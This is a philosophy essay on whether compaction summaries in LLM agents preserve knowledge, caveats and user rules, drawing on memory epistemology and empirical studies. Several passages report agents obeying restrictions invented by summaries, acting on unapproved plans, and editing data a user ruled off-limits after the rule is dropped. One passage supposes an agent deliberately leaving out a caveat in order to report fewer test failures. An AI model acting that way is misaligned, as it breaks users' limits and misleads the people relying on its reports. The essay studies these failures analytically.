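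The case for counting a compaction summary as part of the agent's mind is stronger than the case for counting Otto's diary as part of his. Otto has to find the right page, while the summary is in the model's context at every call, and the agent normally acts on it without question. But the summary in the running example no longer contains the trial, whereas Otto's diary still contains the name of his source. So even if the summary is part of the agent's mind, the extended mind contains the conclusion without its grounds.

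It might be different if the software saved the full history and let the agent search it. Feldman and Conee distinguish evidence a person has stored from evidence she could easily get. A train passenger who has just woken up could learn about the landscape by opening his eyes, but he isn't yet justified in believing anything about it. The trial recorded in the saved history is stored evidence if that history is part of the agent's mind. Otherwise, the agent is like the passenger and has to look at the history before the trial can justify anything.

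Michaelian's account of memory also creates a difficulty for the diary comparison. Clark and Chalmers's argument depends on Otto's notebook working as ordinary memory does. But Michaelian holds that memory often adds content of its own, while a notebook returns only the words someone put into it. If Michaelian is right, the notebook doesn't do what other people's memories do, however much Otto depends on it.

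This counts against the diary more clearly than against the summary, since a model composes each summary anew. But between compactions, the summary is as fixed as a page of Otto's diary. Even if summaries resemble human memory, Michaelian's view gives preservationists little support. Frise notes that Michaelian doubts whether memory typically stores beliefs, and if a belief isn't stored, its warrant isn't preserved either.

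### Does a restarted agent already hold the belief?

Epistemic conservatives such as Gilbert Harman and McGrath hold that believing something is alone enough to make it prima facie rational to go on believing it. On this view, the agent could have a warrant that doesn't depend on its original evidence or on the reliability of its summaries.

McGrath supports this with an example of a belief that has nothing else in its favour. Suppose your six-year-old son once told you that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War. You believed him, though you had good reason not to, and have since forgotten where you got the idea. The belief is false, but from your present point of view it looks just like your belief that there were three Punic Wars, so it would be arbitrary to drop one and keep the other. McGrath concludes that it is rational to keep both. He doesn't think this requires evidence about your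 memory, since a young child may be unable even to think about such evidence.

The obvious objection is that people shouldn't be able to make a belief rational just by adopting it. A gambler who reasons that red is due after a run of black has no good reason for his belief, and he doesn't gain one by holding it for a minute. McGrath replies that the gambler still remembers how he reached his conclusion and could see the mistake with ordinary human abilities. His present perspective contains everything he needs for a defeater, and that is enough to remove his right to the belief. In the Hannibal case, you have forgotten what you would need for a defeater.

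Critics also complain that conservatism favours a person's own beliefs merely because they are hers. McGrath answers that we may presume that any belief, whoever holds it, was properly formed and maintained. If that is right, the presumption should also cover a summary that a different model wrote, as long as it expresses what that model believed.

It is harder to say whether an agent has a belief to keep. McGrath defends conservatism for retained beliefs, and his final principle applies mainly to beliefs people have held in memory for a long time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difficulty for conservatism using Vic, a newly created twin much like Smith's. When Vic first exists, he has no earlier beliefs, so conservatism gives him no justification for what he believes. A moment later it does, because he now has beliefs from the moment before, even if nothing in his mind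 has changed.

An agent that restarts from a summary may go through the same change. At the first call after compaction, it takes up a belief from the text, and conservatism doesn't help it because the belief is new. By the second call, it has apparently held the belief for a few seconds, so conservatism allows it to keep the belief. One uneventful call seems too little to make that difference. If every call is a new thinker, the second call has no earlier belief either, and conservatism never applies. The difficulty goes away only if the agent is the whole loop and has held the belief since before compaction.

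Conservatism would give the agent some right to believe the file path and its conclusion about the date format, without any evidence about summaries. It can't do the same for the instruction to send the user a report, because the agent didn't believe there was such an instruction until the summary introduced it. Once the agent had held that belief for a while, conservatism would give it some right to that belief too, unless something in the context counted against it. The user's original request is still in the fixed prompt and doesn't mention a report. That gives the agent some reason for doubt, but not a conclusive one, because as far as the agent can now tell, the user may have asked for the report later.

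## Does a rewritten entry still state what the agent learned?

The thinker who proves that $n^2 - 1$ is divisible by 8 for odd $n$ may reuse the formula from step 2, $4k(k + 1)$, without repeating the algebra, but only if she remembers it correctly. If she remembers it as $4k(k + 2)$, her algebra doesn't support that formula. Memory can preserve the warrant for a claim only if it also preserves the claim. A file path is easy to preserve because a model can copy it. Other entries may be shorter or vaguer than anything in the history, or make a stronger claim, and theories of memory disagree about how much a belief can change and still be the same belief.

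### How much a memory may change

In *Self-Knowledge and the Bounds of Authenticity*, Bernecker (2009) proposes that you can know what you used to think without remembering its exact content. If memory had to preserve content exactly, people would remember very little. Suppose you once believed that an assassin killed President Kennedy, and today you remember only having believed that Kennedy died of unnatural causes. Bernecker accepts that you still know something about what you used to believe, because the first belief entails the second. He would not accept this if you had believed only that Kennedy had died and now seemed to remember believing that an assassin killed him. Under this standard, memory may lose information but not add any. In his book on memory, Bernecker applies the same idea to remembering in general, which he thinks requires similar but not identical content.

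Entailment alone is too weak a requirement. Every claim entails every logical truth, so your belief about the assassin would count as a belief in every theorem of logic. Bernecker therefore uses a stricter notion from relevance logic, on which one claim entails another only if the first can help prove the second.

Bernecker also separates what follows from a memory alone from what follows only with an added premise. Kennedy's assassination in 1963 implies that Jacqueline Kennedy became a widow that year only given that the two were married. Someone who believed only that Kennedy was killed, and who now reports having believed that she became a widow, has added that premise, so Bernecker classes the result as inference. He also allows that a conviction may come back as a mere belief, because that only loses strength, but he holds that memory alone can't turn a weak belief into a conviction.

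Bernecker's theory lets memory update tenses and drop details but forbids additions. Michaelian finds this too strict. He relies on a psychological account in which the mind forms memories by selecting some of what comes in, abstracting the meaning from the wording, interpreting it using prior knowledge, and integrating the results into one representation. Selection and abstraction only remove content, but interpretation adds some. Michaelian therefore objects that Bernecker's theory classifies many ordinary memories as merely apparent ones.

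Bernecker's limit makes sense for preserved warrant, whoever is right about the word "remember". If the original belief was true, whatever it entails is also true, so good grounds for the belief are good grounds for what it entails. Content that memory adds needs other support, which Michaelian says comes from the reliability of the process. A time-slice theorist needs no such standard, because on her view an entry's warrant depends on present evidence, whether or not the entry matches an earlier belief.

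### From copying to inventing

A summariser can do at least seven things to a statement. The examples below extend the case of the agent repairing a program.

| What the summariser does | In the history | In the summary | Does it follow? | Can memory preserve its warrant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | The path of the file that handles dates | The same path | Yes, if nothing has moved | Yes |
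| Paraphrases | "12 of the 15 files use the date library" | "All but three of the 15 files use the date library" | Yes | Yes |
| Drops a conjunct | "The file handles dates and is 900 lines long" | "The file handles dates" | Yes | Yes |
| Drops a qualifier | "On the outdated build, 3 of 212 tests fail" | "3 of 212 tests fail" | No | No |
| Merges two findings | One run used the current build and crashed; another used an outdated build and had 3 failures | "The run on the current build had 3 failures" | No | Only for the separate findings |
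| Infers | The failures stopped when the agent undid the change | "Another part of the program still expects the old date format" | Only with further premises | No, but the inference may justify it |
| Invents | Nothing | "Send the user a report" | No | No, since there is nothing to preserve |

Copying an entry word for word is not always safe, because present-tense beliefs need the updating that Matthen describes. If the agent repairs one test after the run, a copy that gives the count in the present tense becomes false, so a faithful summary has to put the count in the past tense.

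Matthen also describes how people date what they remember. He can place yesterday's lunch by retracing his steps since then. For an older event, such as an election in Iran, he has to recall what else was going on. He remembers reading about it while thinking about his move to Toronto. A summary can easily lose this kind of sequence. If it lists "3 tests fail" and "restored the old date format" without their order, the agent can't tell whether the count describes the program before or after the repair.

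A paraphrase that replaces a name with a description can depend on information that the original belief did not. In Bernecker's example, someone who believed that an assassin killed Kennedy now reports having believed that an assassin killed the 35th President. Both refer to the same man, but the report relies on the further information that Kennedy was the 35th President. Philosophers usually test for such differences by asking whether a rational person could accept a claim when thinking of its subject in one way and doubt it when thinking of the same subject in another. *Memory-based modes of presentation* (Recanati, 2024) extends this comparison to one person's thoughts at different times. If an agent knew a file by its path and the summary calls it "the date module", the agent could reasonably wonder whether the file at that path is the date module. It would need the further premise that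 it is to recover what it knew.

People also make mistakes when they remember the gist but not the wording. Michaelian cites experiments in which people study a list of related words and later "recognise" a theme word that was never on it. One explanation is that the mind stores both the exact words and their gist, and the gist is easier to retrieve. A summariser that records the gist of an investigation could similarly include a finding that fits the investigation but that nobody made.

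### Losing part of a claim

Dropping a conjunct and dropping a qualifier both shorten a statement, but they affect its chances of being true differently. Let $A$ be the claim that the date-format change causes the failures, and $B$ the claim that the fault lies in the code for invoices. Suppose the agent's evidence makes $A$ 90% likely and, if $A$ is true, makes $B$ 70% likely. Then

$$P(A \wedge B) = 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63.$$

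If the summary drops $B$, what remains is 90% likely. This holds for any numbers, because

$$P(A) = P(A \wedge B) + P(A \wedge \neg B) \geq P(A \wedge B).$$

Joining claims has the opposite effect. Ten independent findings that are each 95% likely have about a 60% chance of all being true, so an entry that combines them deserves less confidence than any one of them alone.

Now let $C$ be the claim that the test run used the current build, and $D$ the claim that 3 of 212 tests fail in the current program. What the run supports is a conditional claim: if the build was current, the count is right. Suppose $D$ is 98% likely given $C$ and 30% likely otherwise, and the agent can't yet tell which build it used, so $C$ is 50% likely. Without the condition,

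$$P(D) = 0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.64.$$

The agent had excellent grounds for the conditional claim but has rather poor grounds for the bare one. Once it learns that the build was outdated, the bare claim is only 30% likely, while the conditional claim is as well supported as before.

Deleting words from an entry can make its claim weaker or stronger. If a summariser deletes "in the payments folder" from "a test in the payments folder fails", the result is weaker and still true. If it deletes the same words from "no test in the payments folder fails", the result is stronger and may well be false. So a summariser told to leave things out but never add anything could still overstate what the agent found.

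*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), which proposes a separate store for facts, argues that the first things lost in summarising are exact values, edge cases and exceptions to general rules. Its example is a summary that describes the cancer drug erlotinib as effective against several related enzymes but omits the measurements of how strongly it acts on each. That summary is vague, but it follows from the data. Dropping an exception is worse, because the rule then covers cases that the original excluded.

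Rewriting an entry can also make it more likely to be true but less useful. Suppose the agent recorded that the date-format change causes the failures, then rewrote this as "The date-format change or the new library causes the failures." The new version is at least as likely to be true, but it might send the agent to inspect a library that nobody had reason to suspect. Bernecker classifies the step from a claim to such an "or" statement as inference, because the second half is new.

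### Thoughts that refer back

Christensen and Kornblith argued that human memory reconstructs what it stores and so brings empirical justification into every inference. Lawlor (2002), in *Memory, Anaphora, and Content Preservation*, sides with Burge but thinks his defenders need to specify how memory keeps content the same. She proposes that memory works by anaphoric thinking. In the sentence "Ana missed the ferry, so she took a taxi", "she" is an anaphor because it gets its reference from "Ana". A listener who follows the sentence doesn't need separate evidence about who took the taxi. If a later thought refers back to an earlier one in a similar way, it takes its content from the earlier thought without a second act of interpretation that could go wrong.

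Lawlor treats anaphoric thinking as a basic feature of how minds are built, though she doesn't think the mind contains pronouns. She concludes that the analogy between memory and testimony has limits. If she is right, a person who uses an earlier step of a proof can be sure of using the same step in a way that a person reading someone else's notes can't.

Names are a more reliable way for a summary to refer back than pronouns or phrases like "the error above". Once the text above is gone, the agent can only guess which error the summariser meant. A copied file path still refers to the same file even if the agent has forgotten everything else about it, though the rest of the sentence can still be wrong about that file.

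Text that the software carries forward unchanged, such as the latest action and its output, is the closest thing to anaphora, because it has its present wording only because the earlier text had it. When a model composes a new sentence about an old finding, the agent relies on the new words. If that sentence was meant to report the count for the outdated build but omits the build, nothing connects the agent's new belief to the correct, qualified one.

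Referring back successfully would not be enough to make a summary a memory. If Ana tells Ben that the ferry left early, he can reply "It was nearly empty", relying on her to settle which ferry they are discussing. An agent might likewise take up a reference from a summary written by a different model. So Lawlor's mechanism could explain how content stays the same without showing that the agent keeps its own belief.

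A developer could also save the full history and let the agent look up what an entry meant. Salle and colleagues wrote the context to a file before each compaction, but this did not consistently improve on ordinary self-summaries. They measured task success, so the result doesn't show whether agents understood their entries better. An agent also has no reason to check an entry unless it suspects the entry is unclear.

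### Can new content bring new justification?

Some entries go beyond anything in the history. The philosophers Tooming and Miyazono have a test for whether memory creates justification in such cases. They separate producing new content, which psychologists agree memory does, from producing new justification. On their account, memory creates justification for a belief only if two conditions hold:

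1. The person now has justification from memory for believing it.
2. At no earlier time did she have prima facie propositional justification for it from another source.

Both conditions concern the reasons available to her, whether or not she had formed the belief. This rules out easy cases, such as Clifford's roadworks, where perception had arguably already supplied the reasons and memory only forms the belief. Tooming and Miyazono treat late understanding similarly. If someone stores information she lacks the concepts to understand and learns those concepts years later, they think the learning only enables her to use grounds she already had. An agent that copies an error code and later finds out what it means would be in a similar position.

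Tooming and Miyazono use the test to pose a dilemma for anyone who infers new justification from new content. Naomi once ate a chicken sandwich at Popeyes and a cheeseburger at McDonald's, but she remembers eating a chicken sandwich at McDonald's. If this memory doesn't justify believing that she did, it has created no justification. If it does, her past meals had presumably already given her enough to infer the same thing reasonably, though mistakenly. The same applies when she remembers five trees beside a road where she saw three. The dilemma also applies to the merged test run in the table, which combines one run's build with another's result. Tooming and Miyazono do not aim the dilemma specifically at reliabilists, and Michaelian can still say that a reliable process justifies the belief it produces, whatever the person could have inferred earlier.

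Tooming and Miyazono nevertheless think that memory sometimes creates justification. Their evidence comes from experiments on event completion. Strickland and Keil showed people videos of a man kicking a ball, some of which left out the moment of contact. When the video then showed the ball in flight, viewers who had not seen the contact reported having seen it 74% of the time in one experiment and 55% in another. When the ending was irrelevant to the kick, the rates were 51% and 28%. Later experiments suggested that people fill in the gap when the movement is continuous, even if the event is unfamiliar, and that they still do so after learning that the study concerns false memories.

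Tooming and Miyazono conclude that memory draws on principles about moving objects that conscious reasoning can't access. In their example, Naomi takes a shot at goal, falls over, and doesn't see the ball again until it is in the net. Years later she remembers the ball's whole path. If the remembered path is right because her memory applied those principles, her memory justifies her belief about the path, and no other source could have justified it earlier.

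The argument is weakest at its second condition. Naomi knew that balls don't jump from one place to another, so she could have worked out at the time that the ball flew from her foot to the net. She probably could not have worked out its exact curve. Her belief about the curve is therefore a better candidate for justification from memory alone, but the curve is also the detail her memory is least clearly reliable about. The argument also covers only memories of events in one's own life, which resemble an agent's log of its actions more than its notes about a program.

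In the table, the inferred entry states that another part of the program still expects the old date format. If the trial and the error messages support this, the agent had propositional justification for it before the summariser wrote anything, even though the agent never drew the conclusion, so the second condition fails. If they don't support it, the first condition fails.

An entry could avoid this dilemma if the summariser used knowledge that the agent lacked. That is unlikely when the same model is both agent and summariser. A separate, better model might have such knowledge, but then it seems more natural to say that the agent learned the summary's content from another model. An inferred entry can therefore be well justified even though compaction did not create its justification.

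The invented request for a report clearly meets the second condition, since nothing before the summary supported it. Whether it meets the first depends on the theory of memory. Burge and Owens hold that memory can't justify a belief that began with no warrant. On Pollock's view, seeming to remember something is prima facie evidence for it. If reading a summary counts as seeming to remember, the agent gains some justification for believing that the user wants a report, and the summariser's mistake is an example of memory creating justification. Tooming and Miyazono set views like Pollock's aside because they make how memory actually works irrelevant. A defender of Pollock can reply that the justification is only prima facie, and that it is defeated if the agent has evidence that summaries often contain invented material.

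### How much of a summary has a source

Min and Chen measured how often this happens. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna three times on each of 90 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps and users, and had it write summaries using the prompt from OpenClaw, a widely used agent system. The 667 summaries contained 26,881 entries under five headings. They used a separate model, Jev, which returns a probability instead of text, to judge whether each entry contained information from the environment's outputs or from the previous summary.

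| Part of the summary | Entries | Share unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open tasks | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

The percentages are upper bounds, because Jev often classified supported entries as unsupported. Min and Chen tested it on 300 decisions and open tasks labelled by other language models. Jev was nearly always right when it classified an entry as supported, but it identified only 64.2% of the supported entries. The published rates imply that the other models labelled fewer than a fifth of the sampled entries unsupported, while Jev labelled nearly half that way.

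Much of the 86.1% for user requests probably consists of requests that the user really made. The study does not count the user's task as a source, because the agent can still see it after compaction, but OpenClaw automatically puts the task at the top of each summary's pending requests. With 667 summaries and 1,384 pending-request entries, the task itself must make up nearly half of the entries.

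*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) gets much lower rates with a narrower test, which counts only summaries that impose a restriction or grant a permission with no basis in the history. In fresh tests, 1.2–2.4% of the readable summaries contained a restriction that two AI readers agreed was unsupported, and 0.1–1.3% contained such a permission. The AI readers saw only summaries that an automatic rule had flagged, so they could have missed some. The paper also describes a case reported by OpenAI, in which an agent obeyed restrictions that its predecessor had made up.

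All these rates measure what summaries add. A summary could contain only supported entries and still leave out most of what the agent needs.

### Is writing the next step remembering?

Compaction prompts encourage summarisers to go beyond the record. Min and Chen collected 29 of these prompts from agent systems' public code and documentation. Eighteen include an instruction to state what the agent has decided, 17 include one to state what it still has to do, and 21 include at least one of the two. The Codex prompt, reproduced in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), includes instructions to give key decisions and "clear next steps". Codex then presents the summary to the agent as the work of "another language model", whichever model wrote it.

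Min and Chen conclude that every compaction is also a step of reasoning, in which the summariser works out again where the task stands and what should happen next. This is true of only some next steps. If the agent had already decided to restore the old date format, an entry recording that decision could preserve it. Burge's account of memory covers practical reasoning too, so memory can preserve the warrant for a decision as it does for a step in a proof.

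If the agent had not already decided on the plan, the summariser has reached a new conclusion. That needn't be a defect, since the summariser has the history in front of it and may be better able to plan than the agent will be later. But the plan's warrant begins when the summariser forms the plan, and depends on how well the summariser reasoned. Later summaries could then preserve that warrant.

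We can't tell these cases apart by looking at the unsupported entries, because Min and Chen don't count the agent's own reasoning as a source. By their test, step 2 of the proof about odd numbers would be unsupported, since the thinker worked it out rather than observing it. But that step is also Burge's best example of something memory preserves. So an unsupported entry has no source in the agent's environment, but the agent may still have remembered it.

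How long entries last is suggestive but doesn't settle the matter either. Only 20.5% of unsupported decisions and open tasks reappeared in the next summary, and 5.3% were still there three summaries later. Min and Chen infer that the model keeps writing new ones, because the average summary had about four, whether it was the first (4.3), the second (3.9) or a later one (3.8). But supported decisions and open tasks disappeared almost as fast, with 22.6% reappearing in the next summary and 10.1% still there after three. Some plans must disappear because the agent has carried them out. The comparison also required nearly identical wording, so a plan that the summariser paraphrased would usually count as gone.

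### When agents act on unsupported entries

Min and Chen also traced failures to the summaries. Of 270 runs, 44 failed, and they excluded nine of these because the task's reference solution was faulty. In 29 of the remaining 35, the agent caused the failure by carrying out a specific summary entry. The environment's outputs supported four of these entries, contradicted three and gave no support to 22.

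In one task, the user wanted to send a friend, Leslie, some film titles "as per their request". The summary shortened this to sending Leslie the list of films, and the agent sent every title it had, including ones Leslie hadn't asked for. Fifteen of the failures involved a rewritten constraint like this. In another task, the user wanted a refund, and the summary added an instruction to report the resulting transaction. The agent then submitted a transaction number as its answer, although the task didn't call for one. Invented deliverables like this accounted for five failures.

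22 out of 29 is a high proportion, since fewer than a fifth of the entries in the annotated sample were unsupported. But nine of the 22 come from variants of a single task, and the standards differ slightly, because the previous summary could count as support only in the sample. An unsupported entry also doesn't always lead to failure. One user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded this as a decision to leave meditation out, when the log needed a "no". Two runs failed as a result, but a third succeeded with the same entry in its summary.

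Min and Chen's experiment with a filter gives better evidence about causes. Before the agent sees a new summary, the filter splits it into entries, retrieves relevant passages from the history, and uses Jev to score whether each entry contains information from an output or the previous summary. It deletes entries that score below 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged. Min and Chen tested the filter with two models on AppWorld and on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks, and counted the tasks an agent solved in all three of its runs.

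| Tasks and model | Full history | Ordinary summaries | Filtered summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

Filtering helped in all four settings, by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. Average success rose in three settings and fell by one point in the fourth. The judge cost less than $0.002 per task. Min and Chen used small context windows, of 4,096 and 2,048 tokens, to make compaction happen often, so the gains might differ for agents that compact only after hours of work.

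Given these results, it is surprising that unsupported entries in the annotated sample were correct almost as often as supported ones (90.6% against 92.2%). However, "correct" here means that following the entry would not break any of the task's checks, so a false but harmless entry can count as correct. Only 24 of the 298 entries with a clear verdict were incorrect, which is too few for a precise comparison. Both limits weaken the argument a reliabilist might make from these rates that the two kinds of entry are about equally well justified.

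Removing mostly correct entries can still help if the agent doesn't need them. When the summary restates the user's task badly, deleting the restatement makes the agent rely on the original wording, which is still in its prompt. But the filter did harm when it deleted entries the agent needed. In one case, it deleted a correct note limiting a text message to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered the restriction from the task, but MiniMax-M3 did not and failed in two of three runs. Min and Chen did not test conversations in which the user adds instructions later. In those conversations, earlier messages would also have to count as sources.

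Having the summarising model judge its own entries gave the best result on AppWorld with GPT-5.6 Luna, at 75.6%, but was worse than no filter in the other three settings. When the same requests were repeated five times, the self-judge changed its answer on 8.6% of entries and Jev on 2.1%. The filter resembles the source-checking that Michaelian finds in human memory, but it works better as a separate check while the history is still available.

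### The previous summary as a source

Later summaries look better than they are, because an invented entry counts as supported once it is copied from an earlier summary. The unsupported share of decisions and open tasks fell from 54.9% in first summaries to 39.6% in second summaries and 29.6% in later ones. Min and Chen attribute the decline to earlier summaries becoming a source for later ones.

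Whether this is a fault depends on the theory of memory. If summaries are memory in Burge's sense, a rewritten entry has no more warrant than its first version had. On a time-slice view, the entry's history matters only if the agent has evidence about it.

The filter improves the source for each new summary, because the previous summary contains only entries that have already passed. If the judge made no mistakes, every entry could be traced back through earlier summaries to something the environment had returned. But in the annotated sample, about 3% of the entries Jev would pass were unsupported, and any such entry can serve as a source for the next summary.

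But an entry can have a source without following from it. Jev checks whether an entry contains information from an output, and "3 of 212 tests fail" does, even without the warning about the build. Small changes can also accumulate when each summary rewrites the last. If each rewrite independently had a 98% chance of keeping a claim's content intact, the claim would have an 82% chance of surviving ten rewrites. A system could miss the accumulated change if it compared each entry only with the previous summary. To detect it, the system could compare entries with the original outputs, if it had stored them and recorded which ones each entry came from.

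## What happens when a summary drops a caveat or a rule

The count of 3 failures in 212 tests comes from the history, but the summary leaves out the later output about the outdated build. Like Nora, the agent still holds the belief but has lost a reason to doubt it.

### The test count without its warning

It may matter whether the doubt was right. Suppose the run did use an old build, and the current program fails seven tests. Or suppose the warning was a false alarm, because the script that printed it compared the wrong timestamps. The build was current, and exactly three tests fail. In both versions, the warning looked sound when it appeared, so the agent lost its justification for the count. Compaction then removed the warning and left the agent with the same summary in both.

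Senor holds that a defeater still defeats a person's belief after she forgets the defeater, unless she gains new support. On his view, the agent's belief about the count is unjustified in both versions and isn't knowledge, even in the false alarm, where the count is correct and came from a sound test run.

Senor's principle needs careful wording to give this result. He writes that a remembered belief can be no better justified than it was when the person formed it, and also that a belief can't gain justification just because the person keeps holding it. Both claims give the same result for Nora, because her defeater was there from the start. But the agent's belief was well justified when the run finished, and the warning came later. The first claim alone would therefore let the belief regain its full justification after compaction. Senor needs the second, stricter claim. Otherwise people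 could restore the justification of any well-formed belief by forgetting whatever they had since learned against it.

Lackey holds that a defeater matters only while the thinker believes it or ought to believe it. The agent no longer believes the warning. If we set aside for now whether it ought to, the verdict depends on how the agent got the count. Nora ends up with knowledge partly because her friend Calvin was reliable all along. In the false alarm, the test run is like Calvin, a good source under unfair suspicion, so Lackey should say that the agent is justified and knows the count. The old build was a bad source of information about the current program, and it remains one after the agent forgets the warning.

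On the time-slice view, the agent is equally justified in both versions because its present evidence is the same. Feldman and McGrath's argument about lost reasons for doubt supports the same conclusion. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, the agent must be justified in taking some attitude to the claim, and belief is the only candidate once the agent has no reason left to reject the count or suspend judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Pollock's view, on which seeming to remember something is itself evidence, gives a similar result.

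| | The build was outdated | The warning was a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Senor | Not justified; doesn't know | Not justified; doesn't know |
| Lackey | Probably not justified; doesn't know | Justified; knows |
| Time-slice view | Justified; doesn't know | Justified; presumably knows |

If the build was outdated, nobody thinks the agent knows the count, because the count is false. Even if the current program happened to fail exactly three tests, the agent would be right only by luck. So the dispute about knowledge is over the case where the warning was a false alarm. Senor's argument is stronger there than it was with Nora, because the forgotten warning was good evidence and not a prejudice.

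### Can an agent summarise its doubts away?

If the time-slice view is right, the careless summary improved the agent's justification, and a dishonest one would have had the same effect. An agent that wanted to report only three failures could leave the warning out of its summary on purpose and, after compaction, be justified in making the report.

A time-slice theorist can reply that we should criticise the omission and not the later belief. If a colleague hides a file from you, you aren't unreasonable for believing what the remaining files support. The agent after compaction is in much the same position, except that the agent itself made the omission. This seems a fair reply about blame, but it doesn't make the agent's belief any more likely to be true.

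As a regular practice, leaving out doubts also defeats itself. Suppose an agent has made 100 findings. Eighty have no caveat, and 95% of those are correct. The other 20 have caveats, and only 30% of those are correct. With the caveats in the summary, the agent can rely on the 80 and recheck the 20. Without them, all 100 look alike, and the share that is correct is

$$\frac{80 \times 0.95 + 20 \times 0.30}{100} = 0.82.$$

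The apparent improvement lasts only until the agent learns how it summarises. It should then be about 82% confident in each entry, so it has gained confidence in its doubtful findings only by losing confidence in its good ones.

A summary can preserve a doubt without explaining it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if you remember having a reason to doubt something but forget what it was, you arguably still have a reason to doubt it. The note "There was some problem with this run" would be enough to stop the agent from relying on the count. A general warning that its summaries often lose caveats would give the agent a weaker reason to doubt every entry.

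A duty to keep caveats might prevent the agent from gaining knowledge by losing them. Lackey accepts that a person can lack knowledge because of something she ought to believe, even if she doesn't believe it. Unlike Nora, the agent had good reason to believe its defeater, even in the false alarm. If it still ought to believe that defeater, Lackey has to agree with Senor that the agent doesn't know the count. The warning was mistaken, but that wouldn't change the result, since the newspaper denials that Arthur should have read were also false, and Lackey thinks they deprived him of knowledge.

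But Arthur could have picked up a newspaper. An agent that can no longer reach its history has no way to find the warning, so it is odd to say that the agent ought to believe it. If the agent can search a saved copy of the history, its case is closer to Arthur's, though it would still need some reason to look. Otherwise, the duty can only fall on whoever writes the summary. Breaking that duty would make the summary bad, but it wouldn't settle whether the agent's belief is justified.

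A short summary must also be able to meet any such duty. It cannot keep every caveat from hours of work, but a summariser could follow an instruction to either keep the caveat or drop the claim. If the summary mentioned neither the count nor the build, the agent would have to run the tests again, which it should do anyway.

### Losing a rule

A caveat bears on whether a claim is true, while a rule limits what the agent may do. "The run used an outdated build" is a reason to doubt the count, so an agent that loses this caveat will believe the count too firmly. "Don't edit the payments table" gives no reason to doubt anything about the table, so losing this rule leaves the agent with no belief to assess.

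Lost rules are also harder to recover than lost caveats. The agent could learn about the build by inspecting it, or make the question irrelevant by running the tests again. But it could study the payments table at length without discovering that the user wants it left alone, because the user said so only once, in a message the agent no longer has.

Suppose the repair requires converting old dates wherever the program stores them, and the payments table contains some. An agent that still has the rule would stop and ask the user. If the agent has lost the rule, converting the table seems the obvious step, and it writes "edit the table next." It has relied on no false premise and made no faulty inference. It treats a step as permitted if the step serves the task and nothing it knows forbids it. Any assistant has to work more or less this way, because no user lists everything that is allowed.

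This differs from deduction in a way that makes omissions dangerous. In deductive logic, if a set of premises $\Gamma$ implies a conclusion $\varphi$, then adding another premise $\psi$ doesn't change that:

$$\text{if } \Gamma \vdash \varphi, \text{ then } \Gamma \cup \{\psi\} \vdash \varphi.$$

Someone who reasons deductively and loses a premise may lose conclusions but never gains new ones. In default reasoning, losing information can add conclusions. The agent concludes that an edit is permitted unless it knows of a rule against it, and that a test result is right unless it knows of a problem with the run. If the summary omits the rule or the problem, the agent wrongly concludes that the edit is permitted or the result is right, and may act on that conclusion.

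Burge's account of memory covers plans as well as beliefs. Suppose the agent planned to convert the payments table, and the user then ruled that out. The plan was warranted until the user's rule removed its warrant, and compaction then kept the plan but dropped the rule. This is forgotten defeat with a plan in place of a belief, and a preservationist who agrees with Senor about beliefs should say that the plan is still unwarranted. If the agent first thinks of the plan after compaction, however, memory has no earlier plan to preserve. The plan's warrant then depends on the agent's current reasons, which look good.

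Something like the first case seems to happen in practice. According to *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), which examines how compaction affects a coding agent, users complain of agents that stop following standing instructions or act on plans still awaiting approval. If an agent loses the condition that a plan needs approval, it appears to have permission to go ahead.

Editing the table breaks the user's rule, whatever we say about the agent's reasons. The user never withdrew the rule, and the agent's forgetting it doesn't cancel it. A time-slice theorist can say that the agent acted reasonably on the information it had. That bears on whether the agent is to blame, but the user still didn't allow the edit.

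### How many rules a summary loses

Salle and colleagues measured the loss of rules in long tasks by running four models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) in the open-source tool OpenCode. The results mostly concern the first three, because Gemini used its context slowly and rarely needed compaction.

The test for rules was ProgramBench, in which an agent gets a program it can run but not read and has to write source code that does the same thing. Under the task prompt, the agent may not copy the original, use the internet, or submit anything derived from the original or wrapped around it. These rules come in the user's first message, which this tool doesn't carry over, but the summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist.

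Claude Sonnet 5 then read each summary and recorded which rules it still stated. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. One of the researchers checked 110 summaries without seeing Sonnet's answers. Where they disagreed, Sonnet usually counted a rule as kept when the researcher thought it was gone, so the true losses are probably a little higher.

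| Model | Average number of rules missing, out of 3 | Summaries missing all 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Salle and colleagues attribute the rise to compounding losses, since each summary draws on the last and nothing restores a lost rule. But compounding alone doesn't fit the data well. If every compaction lost each surviving rule at the initial rate of about 31%, an average of $3(1 - 0.69^{10}) \approx 2.9$ rules would be missing after ten compactions, and the actual figure was 1.9. Differences between models probably explain much of the gap, since Opus kept most of its rules while Codex lost nearly all of them at once. These differences may also explain part of the rise. At the earliest compaction trigger, Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Opus about five, so the late summaries come mainly from models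 that drop more rules.

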